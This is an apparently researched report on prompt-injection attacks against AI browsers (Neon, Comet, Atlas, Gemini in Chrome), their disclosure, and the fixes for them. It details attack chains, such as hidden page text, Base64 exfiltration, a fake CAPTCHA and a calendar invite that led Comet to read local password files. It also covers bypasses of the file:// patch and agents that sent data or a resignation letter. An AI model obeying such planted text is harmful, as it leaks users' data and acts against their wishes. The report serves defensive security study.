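Brave held back another finding because Opera had asked for time to fix it. In *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*, Chaikin and Sahib describe a page with completely transparent text. When the user asked Neon for a summary, the text made it open the user's Opera account page, copy the email address and send it to the attacker's server.

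Brave submitted the report through Bugcrowd on 14 October, and three days later Opera's programme closed it as "Not Applicable". Opera explained that its system had misclassified the report as a placeholder because it lacked written steps for reproducing the attack. On 20 October, one day before Brave planned to publish, Opera's staff found the report while checking rejected submissions. They asked Brave to wait and released a fix within eleven hours of finding the report. Brave retested Neon on 21 October and found that the attack no longer worked. Opera published its account two days later, and Brave followed on 31 October.

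Opera's fix is the best documented in this group because the Brave researchers who found the flaw tested the fix before either company published. But Brave reported testing only its own attack, and Opera did not say exactly what it had changed, so the evidence shows only that the fix stopped that attack.

Opera rated the flaw as low-risk, partly because its staff could reproduce the attack in only 10% of attempts. At that rate, the attacker would still get the email addresses of about 100 of every 1,000 people who asked Neon to summarise the page. Opera also argued that the attack was complex, since the user had to visit a malicious page and then give the right command. But the command was a request for a summary, which is an ordinary use of an AI browser. A better reason for the low rating is that Neon was still in early access, so few people were using it.

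### CometJacking: a link with a prompt inside

LayerX's attack on Comet, known as CometJacking, used a link that opened the assistant with a prompt already filled in, much like ChatGPT's "?q=" links. *Is Perplexity Comet Safe?* (Gispan, 2025) explains that the prompt told the assistant to summarise emails or appointments it had helped with, encode the summary in Base64, and run a short program that sent it to the attacker. The link also included a "collection" setting. If Perplexity did not recognise its value, the assistant searched its memory instead of the web.

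Perplexity had a safeguard against sending sensitive data directly, but it did not catch data encoded in Base64. LayerX built one link that sent the attacker all the messages in a connected email account and another that sent the user's calendar invitations. LayerX also claimed that a link could steal any sensitive data the user had exposed to Comet, which goes beyond what these two demonstrations show.

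In CometJacking, a link supplied the instructions in place of the user's own question, as with ChatGPT's links. This is not strictly indirect prompt injection, because the assistant did not find the instructions in content it was reading. A similar fix would probably help, such as waiting for the user to press Enter before submitting a prompt from a link.

Perplexity told LayerX that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". If the demonstrations worked as described, that decision is hard to defend, since one click sent the contents of a user's mailbox to an attacker. Perplexity may have been unable to reproduce the attack, but LayerX does not mention this. LayerX reported no later fix.

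### Guardio's fake CAPTCHA

Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes three tests on Comet, only one of which used indirect prompt injection. In the fake-shop test, Comet sometimes bought a watch with the user's saved card details, but in other runs it refused or asked the user to complete the purchase. In the second test, Comet opened a link in a forged bank email and helped the user fill in a login form on a real phishing page.

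The shop and the email were ordinary scams. They misled Comet about who was behind them, as they might mislead a person, but neither was designed to replace the user's request with another task. A detector that looks for planted commands might therefore miss both.

Guardio called its third test PromptFix, a name that The Hacker News (2025) reported in August comes from ClickFix, a scam aimed at people. In the test, the user received a message that appeared to be from a doctor's office, with a link to blood test results, and asked Comet to deal with it. The link led to a CAPTCHA, where the agent was supposed to stop and let the user take over. Invisible text on the page said that this was a special CAPTCHA that an AI could solve by pressing a button. Comet pressed the button and downloaded a file.

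The file was harmless. Guardio warned that a malicious one could have installed malware, but a downloaded program usually does nothing until it is opened, and Guardio did not demonstrate that step. It gave no success rate for PromptFix and did not mention any response from Perplexity.

Trail of Bits had also disguised an attack as a CAPTCHA when it audited Comet before launch. Guardio's result is therefore further evidence that Perplexity's changes after the audit did not stop every variant.

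### How BrowseSafe works

In November 2025 Perplexity and researchers at Purdue University published BrowseSafe, a system for detecting injections in web pages before an agent acts on them. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz et al., 2025) describes several layers.

1. Developers mark every tool that can bring in outside text, such as one that reads web pages, emails or calendar events.
2. When the agent uses a marked tool, the software collects the raw text and removes any summary an AI has added, because an attacker may have influenced the summary.
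3. A detector scans the text while the agent's main model plans its next step. It splits long pages into chunks and blocks the whole page if it finds an injection in any of them.
4. If the detector raises an alarm, the software replaces the page with a notice to the main model. The notice does not repeat the injection, so the model can't end up following it while explaining the problem to the user.

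The detector is a fairly small language model that the researchers trained on sample pages. It took less than a second per page, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 23 to 36 seconds. The researchers also suggest sending uncertain cases to a slower, more capable model.

The researchers built a benchmark of 14,719 web pages to train the detector and set aside 3,680 of them for testing. About half of the pages in the benchmark contained injections the researchers had generated. They also added harmless features that resemble injections, such as hidden form fields and code comments. Ordinary websites use these too, so a detector that flagged every hidden field would do badly.

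### What an F1 score of 0.90 means

BrowseSafe achieved an F1 score of about 0.90, compared with 0.86 for Sonnet 4.5, the best of the general-purpose models tested. F1 combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of attacks that the detector catches:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

BrowseSafe had a precision of 0.978 and a recall of 0.841, for an F1 score of 0.904. Recall matters more to an attacker, since it means that BrowseSafe missed about 16% of the attacks.

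Perplexity could make the detector more sensitive, but it would then block more harmless pages. The researchers set it to flag about 1% of harmless pages, which could still be a nuisance because an agent may read dozens of pages for one task. If an agent reads 50 harmless pages and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

An alarm is also much less likely to be correct on the open web, where far fewer than half of all pages contain an injection. Perplexity's later data give some idea of the difference. To build BrowseSafe++, a larger benchmark released in October 2026, Chen and colleagues started with about 603,000 pages that a classifier had flagged in a deployed browser agent, plus others that matched suspicious phrases. Three language models voted on whether each page contained a real injection, and 58,036 pages passed. Even if all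 of these came from the flagged pages, only about one flagged page in ten contained an injection.

### Other languages, look-alikes and unusual places

Zhang and colleagues also compared more than 20 detectors on different kinds of attack. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless pages let through, so random guessing scores 50%. The detectors' average score was lowest, at 76.0%, for attacks that used languages other than English. The Decoder reported this as a fall in the detection rate to 76%, but the figure also counts harmless pages let through, and it isn't BrowseSafe's own result.

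Harmless look-alikes also lowered the detectors' average score, from 90.2% on pages with none to 81.2% on pages with three. The detectors were better at finding text in hidden parts of a page than text that an attacker had worked into its visible content. A filter that stops crude hidden commands may therefore still miss a visible injection like the one that worked on Fellou.

BrowseSafe performed well on new websites, but its F1 score fell to 0.788 on injections in kinds of places not covered by its training data. This is a serious weakness because attackers can look for an unusual place to put their text.

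BrowseSafe would not have stopped all the attacks reported that autumn. It did not examine images, so it did not address Brave's screenshot attack, which Perplexity had known about since 1 October. It scanned what the agent's tools returned, but the CometJacking instructions arrived as the user's prompt. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published a separate detector for screenshots, which had an F1 score of 0.93 and wrongly flagged about 6% of harmless screenshots.

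### Attackers who can try again

Suppose an attacker writes ten different injections and BrowseSafe misses each with a probability of 0.159, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets past it is

1 − 0.841¹⁰ ≈ 82%

The chance of a successful theft is lower than this, because the agent must also obey the injection. As with the attack rates for Claude, the formula probably overestimates the risk, since the attempts are not really independent. But an attacker who finds a version that gets through can use it on many people.

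Chen and colleagues tested revised injections on seven agents, with 1,024 tasks per agent and up to 64 attempts per task. The experiment shows how much an attacker can gain by learning from failures.

The 95.41% success rate was the highest of the seven. The rate was 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent, and 65.23% against GPT-5.5, the next most resistant. Attacks that tried to make Sonnet 5 change something, such as a file or a message, succeeded 7.90% of the time, less often than those that tried to make it give a false answer. No detector screened the pages in these tests, but an attacker could use the same process to search for wording that a detector misses.

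Guardio later refined a phishing scam against Comet itself. According to NJIT's *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam*, it took less than four minutes and exploited the browser's tendency to reason about its actions.

### The calendar invitation that opened local files

Before attacking Comet, Zenity's researchers also practised with two Google accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim, sending invitations from one to the other. They revised the invitation text until it worked with many ordinary requests, so that a single attempt would be enough against a real target.

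Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes the finished attack, which was zero-click in that the user only had to ask Comet to handle a meeting.

1. The attacker sends an invitation to a job interview. The description starts with believable details, followed by many blank lines and then the instructions.
2. The user asks Comet to accept the invitation, and Comet reads the whole description.
3. The instructions claim that the usual "Yes" button is broken and offer a fake button, written in the format Comet uses internally to label buttons. They also imitate the reminders in Comet's system prompt, which Zenity had managed to extract.
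4. The fake button sends Comet to the attacker's website. Instructions there, written in Hebrew, present the next steps as a treasure hunt.
5. A real button on the website leads to an address beginning with "file://", which opens folders on the user's own computer. Comet searches them for a file containing passwords and reads it.
6. Comet puts the file's contents into a web address on the attacker's site and opens it.

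In one version of the attack, Comet warned the user only after it had sent the data. In another, it worked in the background and gave no warning. Zenity used Hebrew because it found that a different language made Comet's safeguards easier to bypass. This is consistent with Perplexity's own benchmark, on which defenses did poorly against attacks in other languages.

### Two patches, two bypasses

Zenity reported the attack on 22 October 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it in December, classified it as critical and released a fix on 23 January 2026. The fix, a rule in the browser's code, stopped the agent from opening any address that began with "file://".

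Four days later, Zenity confirmed that the original attack no longer worked but found a way around the patch. The agent could still access the same folders if the address began with "view-source:", a prefix that normally displays a page's code. Perplexity released a second patch on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed two days later that it worked. Zenity (2026) published the findings on 3 March.

Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes bypassing the second patch too, by adding "#.pdf" or "#.html" to the end of the address. The part of an address after "#" normally points to a place within a page, so adding it does not change which file the browser opens. Zenity says it reported further bypasses to Perplexity but does not mention a fix for them. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*, an August 2026 report on a talk by Zenity, says Perplexity had since fixed the flaw that gave Comet access to local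 files. It also reports that only Google had patched everything Zenity found in its browser.

Perplexity was right to take the decision away from the model. The weakness seems to have been in how the browser recognised forbidden addresses, since it accepted several spellings for the same file. The Reddit attack had exploited a similar gap by adding a full stop to Perplexity's own address. A check on the file about to be opened, rather than on the spelling of its address, would probably be harder to get around.

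### The same invitation and a password vault

Zenity used the same kind of invitation to reach 1Password, a password manager that works with Comet. Zenity Labs explains in a second post that the 1Password browser extension could stay unlocked for up to eight hours by default and signed users in to their online vaults automatically. Comet could therefore open the vault, reveal a saved password and send it to the attacker in a web address.

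In a longer version, Comet changed the 1Password account's password and copied its Secret Key, a code required to sign in on a new device. With both, the attacker could take over the account and everything stored in it. Multi-factor authentication would have kept the attacker from signing in, but Comet could still have leaked individual passwords.

1Password concluded that its product had no vulnerability, but in January 2026 it added settings to switch off automatic sign-in and to require approval before the extension fills in a password. In February, Perplexity improved its injection detection, made the agent ask for confirmation more often, and let users block it from chosen websites. Blocking the agent from 1Password would have stopped the attack regardless of the invitation's wording. But when Zenity published its findings, users had to set this block themselves, and 1Password still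 signed them in automatically by default.

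## ChatGPT Atlas, from launch to withdrawal

OpenAI released its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, on 21 October 2025, the same day Brave published its findings on Comet's screenshots and on Fellou. Within about a week, researchers had demonstrated five attacks on Atlas. Only one was clearly indirect prompt injection, though press coverage often described the attacks as prompt injection. In December OpenAI announced that it had trained an AI model to attack the browser's agent, and in August 2026 it retired Atlas.

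### The agent's limits at launch

At launch, Atlas ran only on Macs. Free and paying users could ask ChatGPT about the open page in a sidebar, and Plus, Pro and Business subscribers could also try agent mode, in which ChatGPT opened tabs, clicked and typed. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), a user planning a dinner party supplies a recipe, and the agent finds a grocery shop, fills a basket and orders the food. New users could import saved passwords, bookmarks and browsing history from their old browser.

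OpenAI set fixed limits on the agent, which could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or reach other programs and files on the computer. The release notes, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, add that it could not read or write ChatGPT's memories, or use saved passwords and autofill data. Some of these limits would have stopped attacks on other browsers. The download restriction would have blocked Guardio's fake CAPTCHA attack, and the restriction on local files would have kept the agent out of the folders that Zenity reached through Comet.

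The main remaining danger came from the user's logged-in sessions. Atlas had a logged-out mode, in which the agent used none of the browser's existing cookies and could not enter the user's accounts without specific approval. This was close to the isolation that Brave and Trail of Bits recommended, but it was optional. In logged-in mode, none of the fixed limits prevented an agent from reading a mailbox and typing what it found into another site.

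OpenAI wrote at launch that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the agent and that its safeguards would still not stop every attack. OpenAI gave no attack success rate in the launch post and referred readers for details to the system card for ChatGPT agent, a product it had released in July.

### Stuckey's statement on an unsolved problem

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, gave a fuller account in a post on X the next day. He wrote that "prompt injection remains a frontier, unsolved security problem" and expected attackers to spend considerable time and money on it. Willison (2025) quoted much of the post in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* and called it the most detailed explanation he had seen.

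Stuckey listed overlapping safeguards, training that rewarded the model for ignoring malicious instructions, and systems for detecting attacks and blocking them quickly. Willison particularly liked the rapid response. OpenAI can look for new attacks across all its users, so a successful one should not work for long, though this doesn't protect its first victims.

Stuckey advised people to use logged-out mode for tasks that did not require their accounts, and to keep logged-in mode for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. He wrote that asking the agent to add ingredients to a shopping basket was safer than telling it to go through the user's email and do whatever was needed. Limiting the agent to narrow tasks is sound advice, but limiting it to trusted sites is harder, because much of the text on a trustworthy site can come from strangers. Brave planted its instructions on Reddit, and Radware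 sent its own to a Gmail account. Willison objected that such decisions put an unfair burden on users.

He also tried watch mode, which was supposed to pause the agent if the user looked away from a sensitive site. On GitHub and on a banking site, Atlas kept going while he used another program. OpenAI may not have counted GitHub as sensitive, but its launch post had given financial institutions as an example of sensitive sites. This was one informal test, too little to establish how often the feature failed, but it showed that users could not rely on watch mode that day.

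### Five demonstrations in about a week

| Date in October 2025 | Source of the attack | What the victim did | Indirect injection? | Change in Atlas's release notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Hidden text in a Google document | Asked for a summary | Yes | None |
| 22 | A button that altered the clipboard | Let the agent use a website, then pasted | No | Separate clipboard for the agent, 28 October |
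| 24 | A malformed web address | Pasted it into the address bar | No | None |
| 27 | A forged request to ChatGPT's memory | Clicked a link while signed in | No, but the planted memory works like one | None |
| Late October | A fake assistant sidebar | Installed a malicious extension | No | None |

When *Fortune* asked OpenAI about the early warnings, the company referred the magazine to Stuckey's post, according to *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025).

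On launch day, a researcher who goes by P1njc70r added instructions in barely legible grey text to a Google document. When the researcher asked for a summary, ChatGPT followed the instructions and replied with the words "Trust No AI". Tangermann reports in *OpenAI's New AI Browser Is Already Falling Victim to Prompt Injection Attacks* that *The Register*, a technology news site, successfully repeated the attack.

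This was the same kind of trick that Narayanan had tried on Bing with the word "cow" in 2023. The Google document showed only that text on a page could still control the assistant's reply; the agent did not open another site or send any data. Rehberger told *The Register* that OpenAI's safeguards made attacks harder, but that carefully written web content could still control Atlas's answers or make it use its tools.

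News reports often mentioned this test alongside a warning Brave published the same day. Brave warned that AI browsers in general were at risk, but its new findings concerned Comet and Fellou, and, as Tangermann points out, its post did not mention Atlas.

On 22 October a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator described a website on which every button triggered an attack, according to Android Authority. When Atlas's agent clicked one, the site's code replaced the contents of the user's clipboard with a malicious link. A user who later pasted it into the address bar could land on a phishing page and give away a password or a one-time login code.

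The attack Nolan presents as prompt injection does not need the model to obey any text on the page, so training the model to ignore planted instructions would not help. When the agent presses a button in the course of its task, the site's code changes the contents of the clipboard. Websites can do this to people too, but it is worse with an agent because the user did not press anything and has no reason to check the clipboard.

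On 28 October, OpenAI gave the agent its own clipboard, separate from the user's. OpenAI did not mention Pliny in the release notes, but the change came six days after the demonstration and addresses the same problem. If the separation works as described, nothing the agent clicks on any page can alter the user's clipboard. The agent could presumably still paste a planted link itself.

Users could type either a web address or a request to ChatGPT into the bar at the top of Atlas. *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection* (Jordà, 2025) describes how the security firm NeuralTrust exploited this with a line that began like a web address and continued with instructions in ordinary words. A small error made the line an invalid address. SC Media's *ChatGPT Atlas address bar a new avenue for prompt injection, researchers say* explains that browsers commonly run a web search when an address is invalid,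 whereas Atlas sent the whole line to ChatGPT as the user's prompt.

In NeuralTrust's demonstration, Atlas followed the instructions and opened the firm's website. An attacker could put such a line behind a "Copy link" button, since few people read a long link before pasting it. Jordà suggested that an attacker could also use the line to tell the agent to delete files from the user's Google Drive. NeuralTrust did not demonstrate this, and the agent might have asked for confirmation first.

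Like ChatGPT's "?q=" links and CometJacking, this attack delivers someone else's text as the user's own message, so it is not strictly indirect injection. The flaw was in the ordinary code that classified the user's input, and a change to that code could fix it. Jordà recommends that browsers reject malformed addresses instead of turning them into prompts, and that users choose explicitly between opening a page and asking a question. He also proposes tagging each token with its origin "so the model cannot be confused", but a model can still misjudge correctly labelled text.

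NeuralTrust found the flaw and published it the same day. Users had to paste the link themselves, which limited the danger, but even a few days' notice would have given OpenAI a chance to fix the address bar before the flaw became public. The release notes up to March 2026 list no such fix. In January 2026 OpenAI added an automatic setting that sent some searches to Google instead of ChatGPT. This may have changed what happened to malformed addresses, but there seems to be no published retest.

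LayerX's attack on ChatGPT's memory, published on 27 October, used cross-site request forgery, a web attack much older than language models. Cross-site request forgery works because a browser can attach a site's cookies to a request even when a page on another site triggered it.

1. The user is signed in to ChatGPT and clicks a link to the attacker's page.
2. Code on that page makes the browser send ChatGPT a request to save a memory.
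3. The browser includes the user's login details, so ChatGPT's server accepts the request as the user's own.
4. In a later chat, the model receives the saved text with the user's other memories and may follow it.

The first three steps do not involve the model. The planted text acts like an injection only in the fourth step, much as in SpAIware. Atlas barred its agent from writing memories, but this gave no protection because the request came from a web page's code.

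A server can often block forged requests by checking where they came from. OpenAI had told Tenable in July that it was using a browser header to do this for prompts in links. LayerX's result suggests that requests to save a memory were not checked as effectively. LayerX withheld the technical details, so outsiders cannot tell what was missing.

In LayerX's example, the user asked ChatGPT for a program, and the planted memory made it add lines that fetched more code from a hostile server. Paz describes this as executing remote code, though the user would have to run the program first. ChatGPT's answer included a mild warning that was easy to overlook.

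LayerX called this the first vulnerability in Atlas, although the flaw was not specific to that browser. LayerX argued that Atlas users were more exposed because they were signed in to ChatGPT by default and Atlas was bad at blocking malicious pages. In a test of 103 such pages, Atlas blocked six, or 5.8%. Edge blocked 53% and Chrome 47%.

From these figures LayerX concluded that Atlas users were "up to 90% more vulnerable" to phishing. The number seems to come from comparing the shares of pages blocked:

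1 − 5.8 / 53 ≈ 0.89

Atlas blocked about 89% fewer pages than Edge, but the number of pages that reach the user is a better measure of exposure. Edge let through 47%. Atlas let through about twice as many as Edge and about 78% more than Chrome. Atlas did badly on both measures, but the test measures how well a browser keeps people away from known malicious sites. It provides little evidence of whether the agent would obey planted text.

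LayerX reported the memory flaw to OpenAI and did not mention a reply or a fix. Atlas's release notes do not list a fix either, but that is weak evidence that none was made, because ChatGPT's memory is on OpenAI's servers rather than in the browser. The notes also omit other changes, such as the retrained agent that OpenAI gave all Atlas users in December.

SquareX Labs showed that a malicious browser extension could display a fake assistant sidebar over the real one, first in Comet and then in Atlas. The fake sidebar answered most questions normally but responded to certain requests with harmful instructions, such as a command for the user to run. The Hacker News (2025) adds that a malicious website could also display a fake sidebar without an extension. The attack deceives the user rather than the browser's own assistant, so a better model would not prevent it.

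### A model trained to attack the agent

On 22 December 2025, OpenAI announced that it had updated Atlas's agent after its own automated tests found a new class of injections. The tests used a language model that OpenAI had trained as an attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward when an attempt succeeds and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. OpenAI describes a cycle with roughly these steps.

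1. The attacker model receives a harmful goal, such as making the agent send an email that the user did not request.
2. It writes an injection and passes it to a simulator.
3. The simulator works out how Atlas's agent would behave if it met that text during a task. It returns a full record of the agent's actions and its reasoning.
4. The attacker reads the record, changes the injection and tries again, usually several times.
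5. It chooses a final version, and training strengthens the methods that succeed.

In the soup recipe example, suppose the attacker's first comment simply orders the agent to buy beans, and the record shows that the agent noticed the order came from a stranger and ignored it. The attacker might then rewrite the comment as a correction to the ingredient list. If the attacker had learned only that the first attempt failed, it would have had to guess why.

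The record is especially useful for long attacks. Suppose that a harmful task takes 20 steps and the agent goes along with each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. The attack succeeds with probability

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

About seven in eight attempts fail, and a result recorded only as "failed" does not show whether the agent stopped at step 2 or step 19. OpenAI reports that its attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. It says most earlier automated testing had found simpler failures, such as a model producing a particular phrase or using one tool by mistake.

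OpenAI considers access to the agent's reasoning an important advantage over outside attackers, who do not normally see it. This is reasonable, but Radware could read parts of Deep Research's reasoning while developing ShadowLeak, and used them in much the same way. OpenAI also expects its own attacker to improve as its language models do, although outsiders will be able to use better models too.

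The company then trained the agent against the attacks its attacker had found, starting with those that still worked. It also used the records to improve safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring and the standing instructions in the model's context. If OpenAI sees criminals using a new technique, it can put that technique through the same process.

### The resignation letter

OpenAI published one attack in detail. The attacker sent the user an email containing planted instructions. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and treated its instructions as genuine. It sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive and never wrote the out-of-office reply.

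OpenAI's link check did not help against this attack, which could succeed without sending private information to the attacker. Asking the user for confirmation should have helped. In the same post, OpenAI says its agents are designed to ask before sending an email, but it does not explain why this one was sent. Perhaps the test ran without confirmations, as Anthropic's tests of Claude for Chrome did. Or the injection may have led the agent to treat confirmation as unnecessary, as the email about mailbox hygiene was meant to do with Claude.

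According to the Bulgarian news report *OpenAI признава* ("OpenAI admits") from Dir.bg, the updated agent detects and blocks this attack. That should be expected at a minimum, since OpenAI had the email and could train the agent against it.

### Gaps in the published evidence

Besides this example, OpenAI described its method and said that the attacker had discovered strategies absent from both its human testers' work and outside reports. It gave no success rate from before or after the retraining and did not say how many attacks it had found.

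The most useful figure OpenAI did not publish is the success rate of attacks it excluded from training. A model should recognise an email it was trained on, but users need to know how it handles emails it has never seen. OpenAI also did not report how the training affected ordinary tasks. An agent could resist every malicious email by ignoring all requests in emails, but it would then be a poor assistant for anyone whose colleagues send work by email.

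OpenAI had published attack rates for Operator, and Anthropic had published them for Claude for Chrome a month before the Atlas update. Outsiders could examine those numbers, although they had weaknesses.

OpenAI also wrote that it was finding attacks before they appeared in the wild. Outsiders cannot readily check this, because there is no complete list of the attacks criminals use. The retraining does not seem to have stopped other researchers from successfully attacking Atlas. Gulf News later wrote that Zenity had reported findings to OpenAI in January 2026 that included successful attacks on Atlas, though some of Zenity's tests may have predated the update.

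### Online scams and the warning from the UK's cyber security centre

In the December post, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which people can reduce but probably never eliminate. The comparison fits messages such as the restructuring email, which rely on a plausible lie.

People differ in what fools them, but everyone using Atlas at a given time had largely the same agent, so a successful injection could work on many users with little change. But OpenAI could also retrain that agent for everyone at once, which no fraud-awareness campaign can do for people.

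Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks* notes that the National Cyber Security Centre had warned in the same month that prompt injection might never be fully mitigated. OpenAI and the centre agree on the outlook, but David C's explanation for the centre is more fundamental than the comparison with scams. A person reading a fraudulent email at least knows that someone else wrote it, but a language model cannot reliably tell whether the text it reads came from someone else.

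The centre advised organisations to focus on limiting the damage, according to Dir.bg. The same report quotes Rami McCarthy of the security company Wiz, who says an AI system's risk depends on its autonomy and access. Browser agents have fairly high autonomy and very high access. OpenAI's advice to Atlas users fits this description well, since logged-out mode reduces access, while careful confirmations and specific requests reduce autonomy.

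### New features and wider access

OpenAI continued to add features to Atlas, some of which affected how much an injection could reach. From 18 December, users could create separate profiles, each with its own cookies, so they could run the agent in a profile that was not signed in to email or a bank, much as Brave does with its own agent.

Other changes increased the agent's exposure. In January 2026, Atlas began to import cookies and other site data from Chrome, which could bring a new user's existing logins into the browser along with their bookmarks. In February, OpenAI made the agent more persistent at tedious work, citing the example of extracting tasks from hundreds of emails. This request is more specific than the one Stuckey warned about in October, but it still requires the agent to read hundreds of messages, any of which a stranger might have written.

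A December update let users select text on a web page and ask ChatGPT to remember it. Unlike in LayerX's attack, the user chose what to save, but a selection can include hidden words. There seems to be no published test of this.

### Retirement in August 2026

Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026, less than ten months after its launch. OpenAI had planned to announce the decision on 9 July and give users about 30 days to save their data. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* explains that the company was moving the browser's agent functions into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI wanted to use what it had learned from Atlas to build a more capable browser into ChatGPT, with multiple tabs, downloads, better navigation and account logins.

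The move was part of a wider effort to offer fewer separate products. In April, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, had spoken of ending "side quests" and fragmented interfaces, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*. Search Engine Land reported that the new desktop app combined browsing, Codex and tools for office work. People who preferred Chrome could use ChatGPT there through an extension.

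OpenAI did not cite prompt injection, or any of the flaws researchers had reported, as a reason for closing Atlas. It did mention security when it urged people to switch, but the concern was that a discontinued browser may stop receiving security updates.

When OpenAI closed Atlas, it removed the address bar that NeuralTrust had exploited, but the risks of a browsing agent remained. OpenAI has said that the protections it built for Atlas now extend to its newer browsing features. Those features include downloads, which Atlas's agent could not make at launch. If the new agent can start a download itself, the limit that would have stopped an attack like Guardio's no longer applies.

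The retirement did not undo any changes that an attacker had made to a user's ChatGPT account either. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* explains that the browser's memories were separate from ChatGPT's. LayerX's attack wrote to ChatGPT's memory, which users keep when they move to another browser. A planted memory would therefore have remained in the account after the user deleted Atlas, until the user or OpenAI removed it.

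## What still worked when AI browsers were tested in 2026

During 2025, companies mostly fixed AI browsers one at a time, each after a report of a particular attack. In 2026, several groups ran the same tests on several products, which makes it easier to see which weaknesses the fixes had left. Franziska Roesner and David Kohlbrenner at the University of Washington made the most careful comparison. They tested seven products in late January and early February 2026, about a month after OpenAI had retrained Atlas's agent to resist injections. They assumed that some injection would eventually succeed and examined what the browser itself would still prevent.

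### What each agent could read and do

The researchers built simple pages about an invented person called Alice. They wrote on the main page that she liked cats, and in a frame embedded from another website that she also liked horses. The same-origin policy stops the main page's code from reading such a frame, so an agent that mentioned horses had read something that code could not.

The researchers recorded a "yes" after a single success. When a test failed, they repeated it at least three times in new chats. A "no" in the table is weaker evidence than a "yes" because another request might have worked.

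| Product | Read a frame from another site | Typed text when the user asked | Obeyed a plain instruction on the page | Cross-site theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Carried out |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No | Conditions only |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No | Conditions only |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No | Conditions only |
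| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only after switching to agent mode | Only after switching to agent mode | No |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI mode | No | No | No | No |

Every product saw pages as the signed-in user would, although Atlas's agent did so only in its logged-in mode. Atlas's agent and Claude could also read a password displayed as dots. Copilot ignored frames but read the user's other tabs, including those from other sites, without asking permission. Because Copilot could not type or click in these tests, an attacker would have had trouble getting that information out.

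Some of the restrictions were firmer than others. Firefox showed the user the exact text it was sending to the model, which never included frames. Atlas's ordinary mode sometimes included a frame in its summaries in early trials, but not in the final tests. The researchers suspected that a rule in the model's training caused the change, in which case a cleverly worded page might get around it.

Unlike the others, Claude could run its own JavaScript in a page, because it was a browser extension with access to every site. It did so even inside a frame from another site. An attacker who controlled Claude could therefore do almost anything the site's own code could do on a page.

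### The attack on Atlas

On Atlas, the researchers completed the theft outlined earlier, in which the agent types a summary into a form that submits itself to the attacker. The attack worked both when the attacker controlled the outer page and took text from a frame, and when the attacker controlled only the frame and took text from the page around it.

The second direction is more worrying. Sites that hold private information often refuse to load inside another site's page, or the browser withholds the user's cookies there, but advertisements routinely load as frames inside ordinary pages. The University of Washington compares the attack to an advertisement on an email site copying the user's messages.

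This was a real transfer of data between two websites, though it used test pages and invented text. The researchers did not measure how often it worked, and they called their injection simplified. OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. That reason is strange because the text did reach the other site, although the researchers had not tried to write an injection that would survive stronger resistance from the model. Their point was that once the model complied, nothing else in the browser stopped the text from leaving.

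### Conditions without a working injection

Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could all read the foreign frame and type into a page, but the researchers had no injection that any of them would obey. When the user told the agent to do whatever the page instructed, all three refused, and one cited a security rule against following instructions in web content. The study therefore doesn't demonstrate a theft, but it does show that these browsers had no barrier other than the model itself.

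With Claude, the researchers came closer to a different attack, in which one site makes the agent act on another. A frame contained instructions for Claude to change the surrounding page. Claude asked the user for permission even though the researchers had switched on the setting that lets it act without asking, which counts in its favour. After the user agreed, Claude added the words "Summary Done!" to the outer page.

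Another risk did not require injection. Near the end of the experiments, Comet could list every animal Alice liked because it had combined pages from several sites in its chat history. The researchers point out, though they did not try it on anyone, that a phishing page could leave a false telephone number for the user's bank in that history. The agent might recognise the page as a fake at the time, but weeks later offer the number as the bank's own.

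By the time the University of Washington announced the results, Perplexity, like OpenAI, had declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox still had not responded. Microsoft helped fund the research, and its Edge browser did well in it, but the researchers published their test pages and requests so that others could check the results.

In the paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that people avoid agentic browsers for now. Their milder advice to the public is to be cautious, especially with Claude for Chrome, because it can run JavaScript. That warning concerns how much an attacker could do with a successful injection. It is consistent with the low attack rates Anthropic has published for its newer models, which measure how often injections succeed.

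### How Google limits Gemini in Chrome

Google published a design for this second barrier in December 2025. It extends the idea behind the same-origin policy from a page's code to the agent. Its two main parts are a gate that limits which sites a task may touch and a separate check on each action, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic. According to Parker, in the full design Chrome also hides unrelated sites' frames from the model, and the agent can hand the task back to the user after repeated vetoes.

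Suppose a user asks Gemini to buy the ingredients for the soup recipe. The gate might let the agent read the recipe site, and read and act on the supermarket's site. If a comment tells the agent to open the user's mailbox, the gate should block that action. If the gate fails, the critic should still catch it, because reading mail has nothing to do with soup. A comment asking for 40 tins of beans is harder to catch, because the supermarket is an approved site and the user wanted food put in a basket. Chrome's last defence against this is to pause before the purchase, which helps only if the user looks at the basket.

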